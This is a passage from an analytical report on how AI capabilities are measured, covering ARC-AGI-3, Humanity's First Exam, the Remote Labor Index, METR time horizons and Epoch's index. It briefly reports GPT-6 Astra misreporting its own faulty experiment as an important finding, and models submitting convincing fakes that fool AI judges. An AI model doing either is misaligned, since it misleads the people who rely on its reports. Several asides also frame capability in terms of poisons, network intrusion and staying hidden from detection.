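| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
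| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

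These totals no longer reflect the best systems, since Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The pattern of change across abilities is more informative than the totals. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven abilities improved and three did not change, which is hard to explain if all ten depend on a single ability. The improvements in sight and hearing presumably came from work on images and sound, which fits Burnham's contingent world.

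The total score can also mislead. A system that could not store new memories but was perfect at the other nine abilities would score 90%, yet it could not do a job that required remembering the previous week. People rarely lack one ability entirely while keeping the others, except after brain damage. A harness that lets a model save notes and search them later can make up for some of this weakness, so an agent built on a model that scores zero for memory would not necessarily score zero itself.

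Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to find the level at which each of an AI system's abilities fails. They compare this to high jumping, where knowing that a jumper can clear two metres predicts the next jump far better than knowing that the jumper cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. They chose 18 capabilities covering memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. For each capability, a language model followed written rules to rate existing benchmark questions from 0 (the question does not need the capability) to 5 (only a small minority of people would have enough of it). They then estimated each system's level from the questions it got right and wrong.

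Across the six systems profiled, scores differed more between capabilities than between model families. This suggests that systems from different companies have broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, which would reconcile the two kinds of evidence. If all systems are uneven in roughly the same way and newer ones are better in nearly every area, a single number will rank them well even though none is equally good in all areas.

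Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work required, and found that different jobs rely on a shared core. Employers can usually assume that a human applicant has that core, but they cannot assume this of an AI system. The same applies to harmful work. For example, one can assume that a person with a doctorate in chemistry remembers yesterday's experiment, but not that an AI system with the same knowledge of chemistry does.

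### A general factor without a general ability

A general factor can appear even when the abilities have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two companies each release one model a year. Each unit of money spent on legal training adds 10 points to a model's law score and none to its chemistry score, and money spent on chemistry training does the reverse.

| Model | Year | Spent on law | Spent on chemistry | Law score | Chemistry score |
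|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2023 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2024 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 2024 | 5 | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 2025 | 7 | 8 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 2025 | 8 | 7 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, the correlation between law and chemistry scores is 0.92, and in a component analysis a single "general ability" would account for 96% of the variance. In this example, that factor reflects only the growth in budgets, and no general ability exists. Within each year, the model that is better at law is worse at chemistry, and a company that spent ten units on law and none on chemistry would get scores of 100 and 0.

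Epoch AI gives much the same warning about its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover a shorter period. Comparing only models of similar age and training cost would help to separate the two explanations, but this leaves few models, whose scores differ by little more than the measurement error.

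Burnham suggested testing models on something unusual that no developer had trained for. If the scores still followed the general factor, that would be good evidence for the deep world. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model.

The truth is probably between the two worlds. Language models took over many tasks from specialised programs without developers working on each one separately, which the table cannot explain. But developers now spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if improving one ability improved them all. Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in the contingent world, as long as growth and investment fund it.

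Whether one general ability explains the scores matters a great deal for harmful tasks. If it does, a model gets better at making a poison whenever it improves overall. If it doesn't, the model gets better at this only if somebody pays for that skill or a similar one. Some harmful skills would improve even then, because companies pay for skill in programming and chemistry.

### No true unit of capability

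Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a different objection to the index in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no true scale. Each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat, so it makes sense to ask whether a room is warming faster than before. Capability scores put models in a plausible order, but a step from 130 to 140 may not be the same size as a step from 150 to 160.

In Epoch's formula, the S-shaped curve determines the distances between models. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below, so the formula puts them 3 units apart. Other curves can fit the scores about equally well and would give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the overall results hardly change. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' index values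 and their simple ranks.

Lewis is more worried that benchmarks and models develop together. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the best current models, and they abandon old ones that every model passes. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to ever smaller improvements, the index could still rise in a straight line. Distinguishing this from real progress mathematically requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope, and he sees little reason to believe that.

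Lewis is right that the index can't be used to measure how much better one model is than another. This weakens any claim based on the size of a gap, including the estimate that Astra's maths and software scores are five months apart. It matters much less for the claim that models good at some tasks tend to be good at others, because that claim depends only on how models rank, and Epoch's correlation of 0.73 is between ranks. A person trying to break into a hospital's network also doesn't need a scale of capability, because the attack either works or it doesn't.

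### Predicting an untested task

Given the shared factor, a new model with the highest general score yet will probably do better than most earlier models on a harmful task nobody has tried it on, at least if the task resembles those in the index. Epoch AI compared benchmarks with the index and found a median correlation of 0.90, though the lowest was 0.46. These figures overstate how well the index would predict a new benchmark, because it already includes the benchmarks compared.

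A model's general score does not by itself show whether it can do a given task, because in Epoch's formula the expected score also depends on the task's difficulty. With a capability of 2.65 and a slope of 1, GPT-5's expected score would be 93% on a task of difficulty 0 but 9% on one of difficulty 5. Estimating the difficulty requires results from at least a few models on the task itself. A high rank on the index does not guarantee that a model can do the task either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of the index failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

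The prediction also depends on how skills combine. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a test score is evidence of a capability only given a theory of what that capability consists of. If it is a single general trait, a model has more or less of it. Other theories from educational testing treat skills as separate, and a question may require all of them, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Many harmful projects also seem to require several separate skills. If a model succeeds at two necessary steps 95% of the time and at a third 10% of the time, its average is 67%, but its chance of completing all three is about 9%, assuming the steps are independent. A person who can do the third step would raise that chance to about 90%, so the model's weakness at that step protects much less against a skilled user.

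A benchmark correlation also reflects how developers chose to train their models. Even if skill at chemistry and at making poisons rise together across all models on the market, a developer might be able to separate them by removing certain passages from the training text. The index cannot show whether this would work, because it does not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without those passages.

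## Performance on unfamiliar puzzles and on easy questions

In 2026 two groups of researchers looked for weaknesses that all AI models might share, using tasks that people can do without special training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions. Humanity's First Exam is a set of short questions that most people answer correctly within a minute or two.

### Games without instructions

Chollet created the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Language models' scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet's foundation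 released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on it in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with 135 small games in place of the static puzzles. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

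The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, which is what it means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one of the 25 public games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

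A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes:

level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the model's number of actions, and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. If *h* is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score. The scale is demanding for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

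When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best of the four frontier models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded runs by those two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The models usually noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, but did not work out how that could help them win. They often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and Opus never recovered.

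### What the harness changes

Part of the problem was memory. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". OpenAI found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

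The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions. Each model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it selects. The provider's harness preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, so it tests how well the model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The standard-harness scores for the three later models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and their best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

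| Model | Month of result | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, a very large rise for two months. Many people instead compared the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses.

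The provider's harness seems the fairer test of what AI systems can do. The people in the study did not forget their reasoning after every move, and the memory features are not specific to these games. Chollet made a similar distinction in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Such harnesses can produce impressive scores that do not carry over to other games. One that a Duke University team developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one.

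With the provider's harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model had learned the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were and which moves to make next.

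The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, whereas the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. The 62.7% run cost more, $26,098, because a model that loses its reasoning has to redo it.

Smaller models have not caught up. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. However, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a freely available model that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor and no internet connection. The system tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saves what it learns in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score does not show what the model can do unaided.

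### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a perfect score. Its main reason is that the games are much simpler than the world. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A person starting a business or negotiating a ceasefire has none of these advantages. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

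A sceptic could see this as moving the goalposts, especially since the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. But the foundation had always said that the series measures whatever gap remains between people and AI, and that it would need new versions as AI improved. Someone who thinks 100% on ARC-AGI-3 should have settled the matter would need to explain why success at these games shows that a system can do every other human task.

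A developer could also generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, which would make the real ones more familiar. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests. It gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning colours or the name of the test, yet the model's reasoning correctly matched the numbers to the colours used in the test. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out.

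Learning a new game from fewer moves than most people need is good evidence against the view that these systems only repeat what they have seen. It comes fairly close to LeCun's standard of solving new problems without prior training. It is weaker evidence about tasks where a failed experiment can have serious consequences. A player can press a key to see what it does, but trying an unfamiliar command on a guarded network may set off an alarm.

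### Questions that most people get right

Systems that learn games faster than people do can still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how often such mistakes happen. Its questions cover counting, colours, simple logic, following instructions and other basic skills. In one, the model has to count the mugs without steam at the front of a picture.

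The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise and make a model's failure look absurd. They then wrote variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and again kept only those that some model had failed. That left 315 families of related questions.

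Four people answered the original question from each family, with pen and paper but no calculator or search engine, and got 80.3% right. Kelly and colleagues dropped a family if fewer than three of the four people answered its original question correctly. They also dropped families that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The final exam has 136 families of four questions each, 544 in all. The filtering raised people's accuracy on the remaining original questions to 90.8%.

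The top five of the 18 models tested scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. They made fewer mistakes than the people tested, on questions chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people answered only the original questions and not the variants, but the variants were about as hard for the models. The results don't support the claim that people are generally more accurate than the best models at easy tasks.

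People and models find different things hard. On the full set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and following procedures (76%), while models were most accurate on mathematics and procedures (98%) and least accurate on pictures (83%). An AI judge attributed about 73% of the models' wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. A second judge from another company put the share at 72%.

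Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its reliability by 42 percentage points on mathematics and procedures but only 3 on pictures. Longer reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture.

### Sixteen answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues care more about consistency than single answers, so their main measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%.

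If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, the chance of sixteen successes would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. The observed figure is much higher, so the failures must cluster, and the intermediate figures help to show where.

| Requirement | Expected if tries were independent | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| One question, one try | 97% | 97% |
| One question, four tries | 89% | 96% |
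| Four related questions, four tries each | 61% | 86% |

Failures cluster mostly on individual questions. A model that gets a question right once nearly always gets it right again, and one that gets it wrong tends to keep getting it wrong. If the four questions in a family were otherwise independent, a 95.5% chance of passing each one would give a 0.955^4, or about 83%, chance of passing all four, which is close to the observed 85.8%. Failing one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail a closely related one. Failures also cluster by type, since models do far worse on pictures than on text, but a model can still get one picture wrong and a near-copy right.

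GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so nearly all its errors came from about a dozen questions that it almost always failed. Asking the same question again would rarely help, but asking a slightly different version often would. Different companies' models also fail many of the same questions. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but the models rarely failed the other three.

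Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the models solved almost every family at least once. This standard is lenient, because one correct answer in sixteen is enough. A model that always fails one version of a question may count correctly in general and still lack something that version requires.

Which measure matters depends on the task. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages needs only a few to work, so occasional absurd mistakes make little difference. An agent that has to stay hidden in a company's network for a week may need to get every step right.

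### The jagged frontier

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier". The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do, and it is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Kelly and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 Harvard Business School working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In the Harvard paper's experiment, management consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on most of the tasks than those who did not, but they were less likely to reach the right answer on one task beyond the model's ability.

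The ARC-AGI-3 technical report calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description. In the foundation's view, reasoning models do well where their training covered enough knowledge of a subject and where a tool such as a compiler or proof checker could check their answers exactly. The unevenness would then follow from what developers have paid to train. This explains the models' strength in mathematics and programming, but their weakness at counting objects fits less well, because developers can easily generate pictures with known counts. Perhaps developers hadn't made counting a priority. Part of the jaggedness also comes from judging models by what humans find difficult. People count mugs without effort but make mistakes in logical deductions that models almost always get right, so human abilities could also look jagged if models were the standard.

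Some of these gaps have closed quickly. An AI system took about five years to score 75% on the first ARC-AGI test, but less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. On the sixteen-answer measure of Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 49.7%, and its November successor scored 73.7%. A current failure is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, particularly when the task is easy to repeat and score. In March the foundation wrote that highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation was "still well outside our reach", and by September a model was learning its games in fewer moves than people. This does not refute the claim about innovation, but it is a reason to be cautious when estimating how far away any capability is.

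The remaining gaps may not close at the same rate. The gaps that closed fastest were those that someone had turned into an automatically scored test, which let developers measure their progress. Nobody has a test like that for a nurse's judgement or a diplomat's tact. There is also no complete list of human cognitive tasks, so counting the benchmarks that models have mastered cannot show how many weaknesses remain.

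## Performance on paid work, judgement and physical tasks

AI systems do much worse at whole paid jobs than at exams, although they are improving quickly at both. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a paid job requires someone to find out what the client wants, gather the right material, use several programs and notice when the result looks wrong.

### Freelance projects

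The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects that clients commissioned from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the work a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

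According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The last three rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

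One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models', but the prongs holding the stone looked crude. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. A third wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center thought no client would accept any of Fable 5's three attempts as finished work.

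The testers tried hard not to handicap the models. Each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. It could operate these by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. It had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, the testers added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. The first agent revised the draft until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

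Earlier models had weaker harnesses, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from the better harness rather than better models. The rise is still a real gain in what AI systems can do, since anyone can build a similar harness.

The July results also predate the current models. The Center thought agents were worst at operating graphical software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Newer models would therefore probably do better on the freelance projects, though a seven-point gain on OSWorld does not suggest that they would complete most of the projects.

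### Why people still grade the work

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the testers built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted its threshold on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human judges' 3.3%. Then they tried it on two models they hadn't used to set the threshold.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the AI judge |
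|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made the new ones look two to three times as good as they were. This can happen when a judge relies on pictures. For its bathroom project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and untextured. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents are bad at.

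Judging these projects is nearly as hard as doing them. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because a developer who rewarded a model for satisfying an unreliable judge might partly be teaching it to make convincing fakes.

### Work at a research organisation

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems some of Epoch AI's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to the AI. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

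An AI that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it missed can be the hardest ones. For example, the models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Astra set the text limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

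An employee would have to notice the mistake and then redo that experiment. Hong and colleagues think this helps explain why AI's effect on the economy has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores. A draft that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save some time, but someone still has to check all of it.

None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the employee standard either. However, Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks AI can do will always show AI failing, so the dropped tasks are as informative as the scores on the remaining ones.

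### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on longer work is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it by timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software-related tasks, then giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted an S-shaped curve of the same type as in Epoch's index:

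chance of success = σ(β × log₂(H / t))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *H* is the model's time horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.6 would have these chances:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
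| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. It does not mean that anyone could safely leave the model to do a day's work, because the model would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person up to about 1.6 hours.

In METR's original data, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, they usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

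The figures for the longest tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take more than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but by March this seemed much too low to her. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, although the harder tasks make the two numbers difficult to compare.

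Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to treating the graph of these horizons as a forecast for office work in general, as many people do, because it measures software engineering. The professionals had recorded how long each freelance project took, so those projects provide a direct test of whether models fail more often on longer work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by length and found that the models succeeded about as often on long ones as on short ones.

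A time horizon is therefore meaningless for that kind of work. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which may be quick for a skilled musician, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The time a person needs seems to predict how hard a software task is for the models mainly because longer programs have more steps of a similar kind. Across occupations, difficulty depends more on the type of work than on how long it takes a person.

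### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

Even in AI research, where much of the work is software, models do worse on real tasks than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers delegate to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the agents' success rates without help. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two figures gives a rough time horizon for this work.

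| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take people 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations from very little data, but they help explain a disagreement. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their success rate rose so gradually as tasks got shorter that they were dependable only on the shortest ones.

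In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the 80% standard to argue that popular forecasts badly overestimate AI. Naam estimates 80% horizons for the models in use at OpenAI and Google from their general capability scores. These estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizons on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

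This comparison is a good reason not to expect a model with a long horizon on benchmarks to do a researcher's job unsupervised. But the 80% standard may be too strict for real requests, because some are vague or impossible, and benchmark designers normally remove impossible tasks. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible for anyone, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

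OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. The agents are still useful to them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

### Judgement

Some tasks have no answer key, so only people who are good at them can grade them. METR included several in its November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and in another, they rated philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's researchers graded the AI-designed tests and considered none of them useful, and that the models rated arguments less well than people did.

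The same report describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". If both statements are right, a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its researchers to use.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured a narrower kind of judgement, using proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong views, and estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

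With only 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done hardly better than a coin flip. The human figure isn't very high either, even though Baig and colleagues removed the pairs people disagreed on. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of judgement, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were better, so a model with unusually good taste could get a low score.

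The researchers OpenAI interviewed made similar complaints about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor work. They attributed all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed to people. They said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

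### Learning on the job

A new employee who makes a poor chart in the first week has usually learned what the editor wants by the fourth. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so it can carry a lesson from one week to the next only if its harness saves notes or its developer trains it again. This weakness explains GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories in the test based on human cognitive abilities.

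Saved notes work well for facts, such as a client's address or the rules of a game, but may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. In Epoch's graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a graph with far too much information. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. More generally, Hong and colleagues found that models were poor at picking up patterns from examples.

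Both main measures cover much less than a month in a job. Each freelance project ends within a day, and even 27 hours of skilled work is only three or four working days. The tests could therefore miss a large weakness in learning over weeks. They could also miss a strength that no human employee has, because one model can work on thousands of jobs at once and its developer may be able to use that experience to train the next version.

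### Physical work

Many jobs combine cognitive tasks with physical ones. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of all working hours. It counts any machine that senses and acts on its own as a robot. In most cases, though, they can do the task only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair are not, since today's robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions.

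Robots are also expensive, and can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them, which is very slow compared with a time horizon that doubles every few months.

Robots and language models together can do tasks that account for about 80% of working time, at least in some settings. Most of the rest is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack. Mollick (2026) leaves out such work when he calls Anthropic's newest models "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs. Even on computer tasks, he finds that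 models are well behind people at important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

AI systems' weakness at physical work limits the harm they can enable less than it limits their ability to replace workers. An employer who wants to replace a nurse needs a machine that can do physical work, but criminals who use an AI system for advice can do the physical part of a crime themselves.

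### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027, and the evidence on its ten tasks is mixed. The evidence is strongest for converting written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's October collection of mathematical results included computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI, and both November proofs that VP ≠ VNP also come with such versions. The bet sets a higher standard, since it requires a system that can convert any proof in the literature.

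A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough to count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, even though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. But under the terms of the bet, it counts only if it was produced with little or no human involvement.

Another task is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, but those games wait for the player to move. In July, models still could not playtest a real-time game. The bet also includes reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents still fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the business that runs finished models for users. The tasks that call for prize-winning books and screenplays depend on taste, so the two men may disagree about whether a system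 has passed.

### Whether gains carry over

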